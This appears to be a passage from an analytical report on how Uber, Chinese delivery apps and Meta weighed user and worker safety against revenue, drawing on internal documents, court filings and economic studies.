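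That same month Uber launched women-only rides in Paris. The company warned that the average wait could be 15 minutes, compared with four for a standard ride, and hoped the option would attract more women as drivers (Fortune, 2024). Uber piloted the option in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit in 2025 and began launching it across the US on 9 March 2026 (Axios, *Uber expands women-only ride option nationwide*, 2026). Women can request a woman driver immediately, book one in advance or set a general preference, which does not guarantee a match. Only about a fifth of Uber's US drivers are women, so riders who request one will probably often wait longer.

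Nilles says Uber needed time to consider the cultural and legal issues and to build a reliable service. The legal worry was real. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US* reported that Lyft, which introduced a similar option nationwide in 2024, faces a discrimination suit. But the expected cost of lawsuits is a commercial consideration, and so is political backlash when a company fears it will hurt business. Uber knew of the harm, believed it had an effective measure and delayed it at least partly because of what it might cost. This measure fits the definition of displacement best of those discussed here. Rose's finding about financially strained airlines does not help explain the delay, because Uber had been profitable since 2023.

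### What passengers were told

Uber says it publishes only five categories because of data quality. Nilles argues that staff can classify the most serious reports more consistently, while complaints about staring or flirting are more subjective. That is a fair reason to separate the categories, but a weaker one for leaving out masturbation or threats of sexual violence. In May 2026 Lyft published figures for the other 16 categories, and it plans to include all of them in its next report. Uber declined to give the GAO more data, saying it needed to verify the data first.

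The motive is clearer for another omission. Executives left out patterns by day and time after being warned in a presentation of "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles says Uber did not want to scare people into driving drunk or walking home. Both reasons could be sincere, and both favour leaving the patterns out. Without them, passengers are much like Akerlof's used-car buyers, who know less than the seller about what they are buying.

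California's regulators voted in August 2025 to release safety data on Uber and Lyft but had not released it ten months later (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*). A San Francisco transport official was still asking for the data in October.

Shareholders suing Uber's directors say the board repeatedly heard that fewer than 40% of users believed the company took safety seriously, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Board Sued Over Alleged 'Serial' Compliance Failures, Sexual Abuse Lawsuits* (2026). If that is right, many people use Uber without believing it takes safety seriously, which suggests that distrust alone puts limited pressure on the company.

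Uber clearly exposed itself to more liability in 2018, when it stopped forcing people with sexual misconduct claims into private arbitration. In Shavell's terms, this raised the probability of a suit. Nilles says the company understood that the change could bring mass litigation. By June 2026 it faced 3,571 suits in one San Francisco court.

### Ride-hailing and traffic deaths

Uber's argument about stranded riders depends on ride-hailing keeping drunk drivers off the road, but economists disagree about ride-hailing's overall effect on traffic deaths. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience* (2023), used the different dates on which ride-hailing reached US cities to estimate its effect, and found that it increased traffic deaths by about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. Driving and congestion also rose, and the effects were larger in cities where more people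 had used public transport or shared cars. Much of this harm falls on people who neither provide nor use ride-hailing.

Anderson and Davis, in *Uber and Traffic Fatalities*, reached the opposite conclusion using Uber's monthly data on trips in each neighbourhood. They argue that the date Uber arrived is a poor measure of its presence, because it may be common in one district and rare in the next. Using arrival dates alone, they found no consistent effect, but using trip data they found fewer deaths, especially at night and at weekends, when people drink. According to Uber's safety report, the reduction is 5.2% where it operates, or more than 600 lives saved in one year. An earlier study by Brazil and Kirk (2016) found no association between Uber's arrival and traffic deaths in large US metropolitan areas.

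Anderson and Davis have the better measure of how much people used the service, though other researchers would need Uber's cooperation to check it. Uber's crash statistics show 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021–22, compared with 1.35 nationally. These rates cannot resolve the disagreement, because a service can be safer per mile and still cause more deaths if it adds enough miles. If Anderson and Davis are right, there is a strong case for keeping late-night rides plentiful, and it applies equally to rides with a camera in the car.

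## Delivery apps and road injuries, 2017 to 2026

Like Uber, food delivery apps mostly rely on contractors, but the people most likely to get hurt are the delivery riders and the pedestrians around them. Customers bear almost none of this risk and want their food quickly, so they give the companies little reason to slow down. The apps use software to assign, time, price, rate and discipline work, a practice called algorithmic management.

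### One delivery, step by step

The Chinese magazine Renwu published an unusually detailed account of this system in September 2020, after six months of research and interviews with about 30 riders. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) is an English translation. The two main apps, Meituan and Ele.me, each had about three million riders at the time.

When a customer orders, Meituan's software looks for a nearby rider with a direct route and usually gives that rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten stops, which can be made in 113,400 sequences, so few riders would try to plan the route themselves. Batches save money, and Meituan's engineers reported in 2017 that better dispatch let four riders do the work of five. But a delay at one restaurant also holds up every customer later in the batch.

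Freelance riders can refuse an offer, but the app limits their choice of orders if they refuse too often. Offers also arrive while they are riding. *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger*, published in The Conversation, reports that ten riders in Sydney described this problem to researchers. One admitted checking the phone while cycling because other riders were competing for the same orders.

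The software then predicts an arrival time and sets a deadline. Meituan studied how fast riders get up and down tall buildings, but it struggled to predict how long restaurants would take to cook. One rider waited so long for a hospital lift that the next six orders were late. Riders can do little about lifts and kitchens, so they make up time on the road. One rider in suburban Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved five minutes per delivery.

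Pay adds to the pressure. The apps pay per delivery, and a freelance Meituan rider who was even a minute late lost half the fee. Meituan also paid one group of freelancers a weekly bonus of 220 yuan for completing 200 orders with 97% on time. A rider who completed exactly 200 orders could be late six times, but a seventh late order would forfeit the whole bonus, worth about 34 deliveries at the 6.5 yuan fee one Beijing rider remembered. A rider with six late orders near the end of the week is in much the same position as the airlines close to a profit target in Madsen's study.

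Full-time riders worked for local depots. If more than about 3% of a rider's orders were late, the depot's rating could fall, as could the income of everyone there, including the manager.

Deadlines also got shorter. A former depot manager said the maximum time Meituan allowed for a 3km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Fast riding can shorten deadlines if the software bases them on past trip times. Suppose an app sets the deadline five minutes above the recent average. If riders obey the law and average 35 minutes, the deadline is 40. If they start jumping red lights and average 30 minutes, the deadline falls to 35, which leaves a lawful rider no spare time for a slow lift. A rider who slows down alone barely changes the average and still pays any fines for lateness.

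Renwu reported that delivery apps used riders' own data to help push them to go faster, but the companies refused to discuss their algorithms. The software was probably not the only cause of shorter delivery times. A manager recalled three "speed up" notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019, which suggests that people at the company chose at least some of the cuts.

### China's fines for late delivery

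Shanghai police recorded a delivery-rider casualty roughly every two days in the first half of 2017. Chengdu police reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties involving riders in 2018. These counts are not adjusted for the number of riders or trips, so they cannot show whether the work was becoming more dangerous.

The companies clearly knew that riders were getting hurt. They ran safety training, and Meituan's app interrupted shifts with compulsory safety videos. One rider who stopped at the roadside to watch a video was hit by a bicycle. The day after Renwu's article appeared, Meituan announced eight minutes of flexibility on deadlines and longer time limits in bad weather. Ele.me let customers choose to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as passing the responsibility to them.

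Meituan could evidently relax its delivery deadlines quickly once bad publicity made strict ones harmful to the company. It had a commercial reason not to do so earlier, because restaurants chose between depots partly on speed. It is therefore plausible that commercial goals displaced safety, but no internal documents like Uber's confirm the motive, and nobody has shown how many injuries the extra minutes prevented.

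In July 2021 seven Chinese agencies issued guidance on riders' pay and safety, which Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* translates in full. Platforms were not to assess riders by the "most stringent algorithm" (roughly, the tightest deadlines that riders seemed able to meet, based on the data), but to choose a more moderate standard and relax time limits. After a rider had made deliveries continuously for four hours, the app was to send no orders for 20 minutes. Meituan lost $60bn in market value in two days, but investors were also reacting to a wider crackdown on technology companies, so the fall does not measure the cost of safer deadlines.

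Meituan promised to "fully implement" the guidance, as Sixth Tone reported, but its fines for lateness continued for years. It began replacing them for full-time riders in 2022. In December 2024 it pledged to replace them with a points system for all riders by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). Its trial for freelancers had reached 22 cities by August 2025, and Ele.me agreed to phase out its own penalties the next month, as Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reported.

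In November 2026 China's official trade union federation announced that Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping, the successor to Ele.me, had ended late fines entirely. The change was part of a deal on algorithms and work rules with 18 platforms, covering more than 25 million workers. *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026) describes the earlier years as a deadlock in which the first company to reform would lose out. If so, an agreement that binds competitors reduces what each of them loses by reforming, as Apple's tracking rules did for privacy.

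Ending the fines seems to have made deliveries only slightly less punctual. According to 甬派's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% in some pilot cities, while complaints fell by 12%. The fines may never have made riders much faster, or the system that replaced them may deter lateness just as well. Meituan riders now lose points for lateness, and those who lose too many must take training or stop accepting orders for a time, which also costs them money. One rider said he no longer panicked at red lights. Another was calmer but still wanted five or ten more minutes per delivery.

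Other changes relax the deadline itself. In August 2026 the delivery companies Meituan, Taobao Flash Shopping and JD promised not to count time spent at red lights in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). One Tianjin rider said that heavy rain now extended a 30-minute limit to about 50 minutes. According to *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026), Meituan also logs riders off after 12 hours of carrying orders and pays some of them for waiting at lights. It made nearly 1.28 million such payments in 2025, worth 70m yuan, or about 55 yuan each. Riders can presumably get round the 12-hour limit by switching to another app.

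### Evidence on crashes

*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) examines whether China's dominant delivery platform causes traffic accidents. Because the platform entered cities at different times, the study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in accidents in cities the platform has entered with the change over the same period in cities it has not. The study also matches similar cities and uses instrumental variables, which help separate the platform's effect from other causes of rising accidents. It found that the platform's arrival significantly increased accidents, especially where customers were more impatient and riders more economically vulnerable.

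That pattern fits the theory that deadlines cause risky riding. But a platform's arrival also puts more scooters on the road, which would cause some extra crashes even if every rider obeyed the law. Like some studies of Uber, this study relies on arrival dates, which are a rough measure of use.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that assigning orders automatically can make delivery riding much safer. Riders for Baedal Minjok, the country's largest delivery app, normally choose their own orders, which means looking at a phone in traffic. The company introduced automatic assignment as an option. Using the company's data and a difference-in-differences method, *Trust under Pressure* (Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) found that adopting it cut accident rates by 60%, with a larger effect among less experienced riders. Riders who had an accident while using the system tended to use it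 less afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it.

Riders chose whether to adopt the system, so some of the 60% could reflect people who had also resolved to ride more carefully. Even half that effect would be large. Automatic dispatch removes a distraction without requiring longer deadlines, so the company gives up little by offering it. Algorithmic management is therefore not dangerous in itself, and its effect on safety depends a good deal on which part of the job the software controls.

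Pay can also affect which routes riders choose. *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes* (Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen whose company paid them by the hour and had no strict penalties for lateness. The survey asked them to choose between a short route and a safer one that typically took about ten minutes longer. Riders were more likely to choose the safer route when they were told how much safer it was, and when they were offered between €0.50 and €1.50 to take it. The choices were hypothetical, and one of the researchers worked for the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Riders paid by the delivery would probably need more persuading, since ten extra minutes could cost them part of another fee.

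### Who should pay for lateness and crashes

Better predictions could give couriers more time, for example by accounting for a slow kitchen. They could also let the platform remove the spare minutes it once needed to cover its errors. *When AI bites back* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this choice as a game in which the platform decides how much spare time to add to an AI-assisted estimate, then the courier decides whether to accept the order and how fast to ride.

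An example with invented numbers shows how the courier responds. A comfortable trip takes 30 minutes, the courier counts the added effort and risk of each minute saved as a loss of 1 yuan, and the fine for lateness is 3 yuan. If the deadline is 30 minutes, the courier rides comfortably. If it is 28, the courier speeds up, because a loss of 2 yuan is less than the fine. If it is 25, speeding up would mean a loss of 5 yuan, so the courier rides comfortably and pays the fine. A fine of 6 yuan would make the courier rush to meet that deadline too. If the fee is too low to cover the effort, the risk and any fine, the courier refuses the order.

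Zhang and Zhang found that a more efficient AI does not benefit couriers and does not always benefit the platform. The platform can fall into a "penalty trap" when late deliveries hurt it a lot but hurt couriers only a little. It then sets tighter deadlines, couriers miss more of them, and the platform earns less. China's apps have ended fines, so they could fall into this trap unless they also lengthen deadlines or couriers fear losing points as much as they feared fines.

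*Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries* (2026) uses a separate model to examine whether to penalise the platform or its independent drivers. One reason to penalise the platform, from Shavell's work on liability, is that riders have few assets, so the threat of a large claim does little to deter them. The platform also sets the deadline. But the rider decides whether to jump the light, and a fine for doing so makes speeding less attractive if the police enforce it.

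Enforcement was patchy in Shanghai's Pudong district, where riders had to wear numbered electronic vests. Riders received 12 penalty points for going without a vest and six for running a red light. Renwu's reporters watched one avenue and found that at times during the day more than 70% of riders wore vests, but far fewer did after dark, when traffic officers had gone home. Some riders who wore vests still broke the law.

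### Ratings, data and lock-in

Riders can install a second app in minutes, but splitting their orders between two apps may lower their earnings. Ele.me paid 5 yuan per order to riders who delivered fewer than 500 orders a month, 5.5 yuan for 500 to 800 and 6 yuan for 800 to 1,000. A rider with 900 orders would earn 5,400 yuan on Ele.me alone, but 4,500 yuan if they split the orders equally between Ele.me and a rival with the same rates. Ratings and ranks also generally stay with the app that awarded them, so a rider with years of good reviews has to start again on another app.

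This makes a threat to a rider's rating more powerful. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), written for Human Rights Watch, reports that drivers in the organisation's research across a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Renwu described a Meituan rider who broke his ankle in 2019. While he was in hospital, the company's system deleted his account because he was not delivering, and he needed the account to claim on his accident insurance.

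Data can also weaken riders' bargaining position. An app that records which offers each rider accepts could estimate the lowest fee that person will take. If one rider will accept 5 yuan for a trip and another will accept no less than 7, the app saves 2 yuan by making them different offers instead of paying both 7. Riders who most need money would then have to make more deliveries than others to earn the same amount. Apps therefore have an incentive to set fees individually, but the Chinese pay scales that Renwu described depended on volume and punctuality, and riders could see the thresholds.

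### Minimum pay and the EU directive

Serious injuries involving food delivery riders in New South Wales rose from two in 2017 to 75 in 2020, as the industry grew. Since August 2024 the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, has had the power to set minimum standards for app workers. In November 2025 Uber Eats and DoorDash agreed with the Transport Workers' Union to seek a minimum of A$31.30 an hour from July 2026. An hourly minimum gives riders less reason to rush, but if the minimum excludes time spent waiting between orders, a busy rider can still gain by finishing one delivery quickly and starting the next. Researchers in Sydney expect that safer, slower deliveries would also raise prices for customers.

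The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge workers, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Article 9 gives workers the right to take their ratings with them, but other platforms need not consider those ratings. Article 12 bars automated systems that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health, but it covers only employees, so riders legally classed as self-employed have no such protection from dangerous deadlines.

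Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026), and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget hataridőre* (Haász, 2026) lists Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in connection with the directive. Regulators can already act under other laws, as the Dutch authorities did in August 2026 when they fined Uber €825m for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Late governments could face fines too. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34m for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late.

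## What Facebook's internal documents show, 2018 to 2025

Facebook's employees wrote down a good deal about what their company knew and why it acted, whereas outsiders can only infer why Meituan kept its deadlines tight. Haugen copied thousands of pages and gave them to Congress and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. US school districts suing Meta obtained other records and quoted them in a brief that became public in November 2025. That month Reuters began publishing a third collection, on scam advertising. Whistleblowers, plaintiffs and reporters all have reason to pick out what looks worst, and the documents that would explain a decision may still be private.

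### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, the software predicts how likely that person is to take various actions on each available post, such as liking it, resharing it or watching more than 95% of a video. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first. The predictions use data such as how many people opened a post in the past hour and how long the user has spent in one part of Instagram over 84 days. These details come from the school districts' brief, Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

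The weights largely determine which posts do well. In January 2018 Facebook changed them to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the new values from Haugen's documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a fuller reshare 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

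The table scores two imaginary posts, a family photo and an article about immigration, using invented probabilities and no multipliers.

| Action | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Article: chance | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Reshare with text | 30 | 0% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.30 |
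| Total | | | 0.60 | | 1.45 |

If only likes counted, the photo would easily outscore the article. Under the 2018 weights, the article scores more than twice as much as the photo because people are more likely to argue about it and an angry comment counts the same as a kind one. If a close friend posted the photo, a multiplier of 2.5 would raise its score to 1.5, above the article's.

### What the 2018 change did

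Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and that he expected time spent on Facebook to fall, which it did. But Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The company therefore accepted less viewing time in return for interaction and daily use, which it valued at least as much.

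Facebook staff soon found that the new algorithm was rewarding divisive posts. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

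Parties and publishers had an interest in blaming Facebook, and none of this evidence measures how much angrier the change made people. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Staff also found benefits, since posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users. Still, several teams had independently warned that the formula encouraged outrage, so Facebook knew of the problem by 2019.

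### Which fixes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that gave a post extra points for the comments and shares it was likely to attract as people passed it on. If the article in the table has a 1% chance of a reshare, and each reshare leads to five further significant comments, downstream MSI adds 0.01 × 5 × 30, or 1.5 points, which doubles the article's score.

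In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In an undated planning note, Facebook staff wrote that they wanted to apply the reduction to all posts in at-risk countries because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. They planned to measure the effect on growth as well as on misinformation.

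Zuckerberg resisted going further. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing the fixes, briefed him in April 2020 and told colleagues he was open to testing, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook knew of the harm, had a fix that worked on some topics, and limited its use. The motive is slightly less certain, because MSI was supposed to measure whether Facebook was good for people, and Zuckerberg might have been protecting what he thought was a measure of well-being. That defence was weak by 2020, because staff had been warning for two years that MSI rewarded outrage. Hagey and Horwitz also report that his concern was engagement. This looks like displacement, though Facebook adopted the fix where it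 thought the danger was greatest.

The angry emoji attracted much of the publicity but is a weaker case. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that emoji reactions had been worth five likes since 2017. In November 2019, staff found that angry reactions were more frequent on civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts than on other civic and health posts, according to a passage from the same article reproduced by Canal Meio. Facebook dropped a proposal to reduce the weight that year, then cut it to 1.5 likes in 2020 (The Hill, *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*). It later reduced the weight of angry reactions to zero, with no effect on engagement (*Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*).

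That result suggests the delay earned Facebook little. A staff member attributed the 2019 decision to caution about treating different emotions differently, which is not obviously a commercial reason. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". In the table, the article would still be well ahead of the photo without its 0.20 points for reactions, because comments and reshares matter much more.

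### Teenagers and hidden like counts

Haugen's documents also included research on how teenagers felt about Instagram. In one survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. In other research, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram deepened bad feelings they already had about their bodies. On another slide, staff wrote that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". They were making a causal claim from the girls' own impressions. Surveys like these cannot establish cause, and independent experiments are a better test. After the leak, Meta published annotated versions of the slides that played down the findings, and one researcher complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus".

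Meta tested one remedy in Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's Instagram posts. According to the documents quoted in the Lieff Cabraser brief, users were "significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves", but ad revenue fell by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta shelved the feature in 2020 and released it the next year as an optional setting, which only 0.72% of users chose.

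The plaintiffs read this as Meta putting profit before well-being, and an internal comment that Daisy was "pretty negative to FB metrics" supports them. Zuckerberg, however, told colleagues that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive, and other staff wrote that Instagram would need stronger evidence of the benefit. The brief gives the size of the financial loss but not of the improvement in how users felt, which may have been small. Like the imaginary network that hid abuse, Meta could measure the financial loss more easily than the benefit to users. Daisy probably meets the definition of displacement, since Meta weakened a helpful measure at least partly because of its cost.

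The brief also adds to the evidence about beauty filters from the Los Angeles trial. Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery in October 2019 and consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended a ban. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, on condition that Instagram did not promote the filters. In an internal paper on the decision, staff listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations and warned that people might go elsewhere. Zuckerberg's concern for free expression may have been genuine, but the company was plainly also thinking about losing users.

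### Private accounts for teenagers

Instagram accounts were public by default, which made it easier for adult strangers to contact children. In 2019 a researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default. Meta's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. According to the plaintiffs, Meta also knew that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages.

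In April 2020 managers decided to keep the existing settings. The plaintiffs say that leaders then asked the well-being researchers to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The researchers wrote a note arguing that strict settings would stop new users forming good connections with people they didn't know, and mentioned the effect on growth only in passing. If the plaintiffs have quoted this exchange fairly, it shows that a company's written reasons may not be its real ones. In August the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching private accounts, while the growth team predicted a 2.2% fall in teenage daily users.

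The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a campaign group's summary, dates private-by-default features to 2024, which overstates the delay. Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private in July 2021 and added broader protections, called Teen Accounts, in September 2024. This is still one of the clearest cases in the brief, because Meta knew of the harm, had a remedy and put it off for more than a year after staff had calculated how many users it would lose.

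It is also a counterexample, because Meta did eventually adopt settings that its own staff expected to reduce use. Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions in Teen Accounts. The figure shows how much more a default can achieve than an optional setting such as the one for hiding likes. It does not show that 97% like the restrictions, because these users need a parent's permission to loosen them.

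### An unpublished study and a 17-strike threshold

In late 2019 Meta designed a study, Project Mercury, with the research firm Nielsen. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Staff said internally that negative news coverage of the company had biased the answers, and a spokesman later said the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

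The objection has some force, because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better without it may report that they do. But every study of this kind has that weakness, and Meta's researchers had considered their design better than outside work. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another asked whether hiding bad results would make Meta look like a tobacco company.

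The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the Senate in December 2020, when it answered "No" to whether it could determine if greater use among teenage girls correlated with depression or anxiety. That is their interpretation, and the pilot summary they quote concerns people in general rather than teenage girls, so the answer could have been literally true while leaving out something the senators would have wanted to know. Ending a study does not count as displacement, because a study is not a safety measure, but it does make it easier for a company to say later that it did not know.

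The most widely reported claim in the filings concerns sex trafficking. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that an account could incur 16 violations for "prostitution and sexual solicitation" and be suspended only on the 17th. The plaintiffs and the Tech Oversight Project describe this as a policy on trafficking, a narrower and graver offence than the one she named. According to Carrier Management (2025), Stone replied that Meta now removes accounts as soon as anyone flags them for trafficking. He accused the plaintiffs more broadly of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

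A threshold of 17 is hard to defend, and lowering it was an obvious remedy. But Jayakumar's quoted testimony doesn't explain the number. Meta might have feared suspending innocent people, neglected the problem or wanted to keep users, so the fourth question remains unanswered. Many of the underlying documents were still sealed when the filings appeared. The *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, later let one school district's case proceed to trial. This allowed a jury to consider the claims but did not establish that they were true.

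### Revenue from scam advertising

The scam documents contain much more about money. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles based on them. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16bn, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Stone called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure.

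Meta banned an advertiser automatically only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Among 100 advertisers who each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 are frauds, but none would be banned automatically. If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning one honest business were as bad as failing to ban 19 fraudulent ones.

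Meta could also charge suspected scammers more to win an ad auction. Suppose this doubles the price of reaching 1,000 people from $10 to $20, and a scammer buys 40% fewer ads. Fewer people see the scam, but Meta earns 20% more from the scammer. Stone said the aim was to make scammers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly. If so, Meta accepted slightly less revenue to protect users.

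In a February 2025 document, Meta told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135m. Meta had estimated that it earned $3.5bn every six months from just the scam ads that carried higher legal risk.

A written cap on the revenue a company will give up for safety is unusually direct evidence of a trade-off. Under such a cap, staff know in advance that they must stop when safety measures would lose too much revenue, however much harm the next measure would prevent. Critics normally have to infer a company's motive from its actions, and the company can usually offer another explanation, such as privacy, free expression or technical difficulty. Those explanations cannot easily account for a limit set as a share of revenue.

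Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Yet the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The cap may have been looser than it sounds, because when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser can fill the space, so the company loses less than the scammer was paying. The cap also covered revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Most companies set budgets for safety, and a budget is evidence of displacement only if it leads someone to reject a measure that would have worked.

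Something similar happened in May 2025, when staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had bought $28m of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8m of the ads. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. On this evidence, the answer to all four questions is yes.

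In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Managers then paused the team's work after a "follow-up from Zuck", in the words of one document, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies to "unlock" revenue, then restored it after finding that half of those agencies' ads broke its rules.

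Checking every advertiser's identity would have made it harder for banned scammers to return under new names. Meta estimated this would cost about $2bn and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue already came from verified advertisers. The first point is fair, since in Meta's own tests verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29%. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

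Meta expected penalties of up to $1bn for scam ads, far less than the roughly $7bn a year it earned from the riskiest ones. In Shavell's terms, it expected to pay for only part of the harm. When Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply. But its software then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue.

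## Experiments on engagement and users' welfare, 2018 to 2026

Meta's records show that the company could usually measure the usage it would lose to a safety feature more precisely than the harm the feature would prevent. Outside researchers have measured both in experiments. These experiments test the claim that what raises engagement can lower users' welfare, so a company that maximises engagement makes its users worse off. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who dislikes toxic posts but cannot resist reading the comments and perhaps replying. Seeing more toxic posts would make this person more engaged but less happy.

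The claim treats three questions as one: whether social media harms people, whether they want to use it less, and whether making a product safer reduces its use. A harmful product could earn just as much in a safer form, and its owner would then have no financial reason to keep it harmful.

### What happens when people stop

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, those who left watched more television alone but spent more time with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher well-being. The gain in well-being was 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

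A much larger trial, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 election, found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, either of which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. According to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*, more than 35,000 people took part, and the benefit was between 15% and 22% as large as that of an average psychological intervention.

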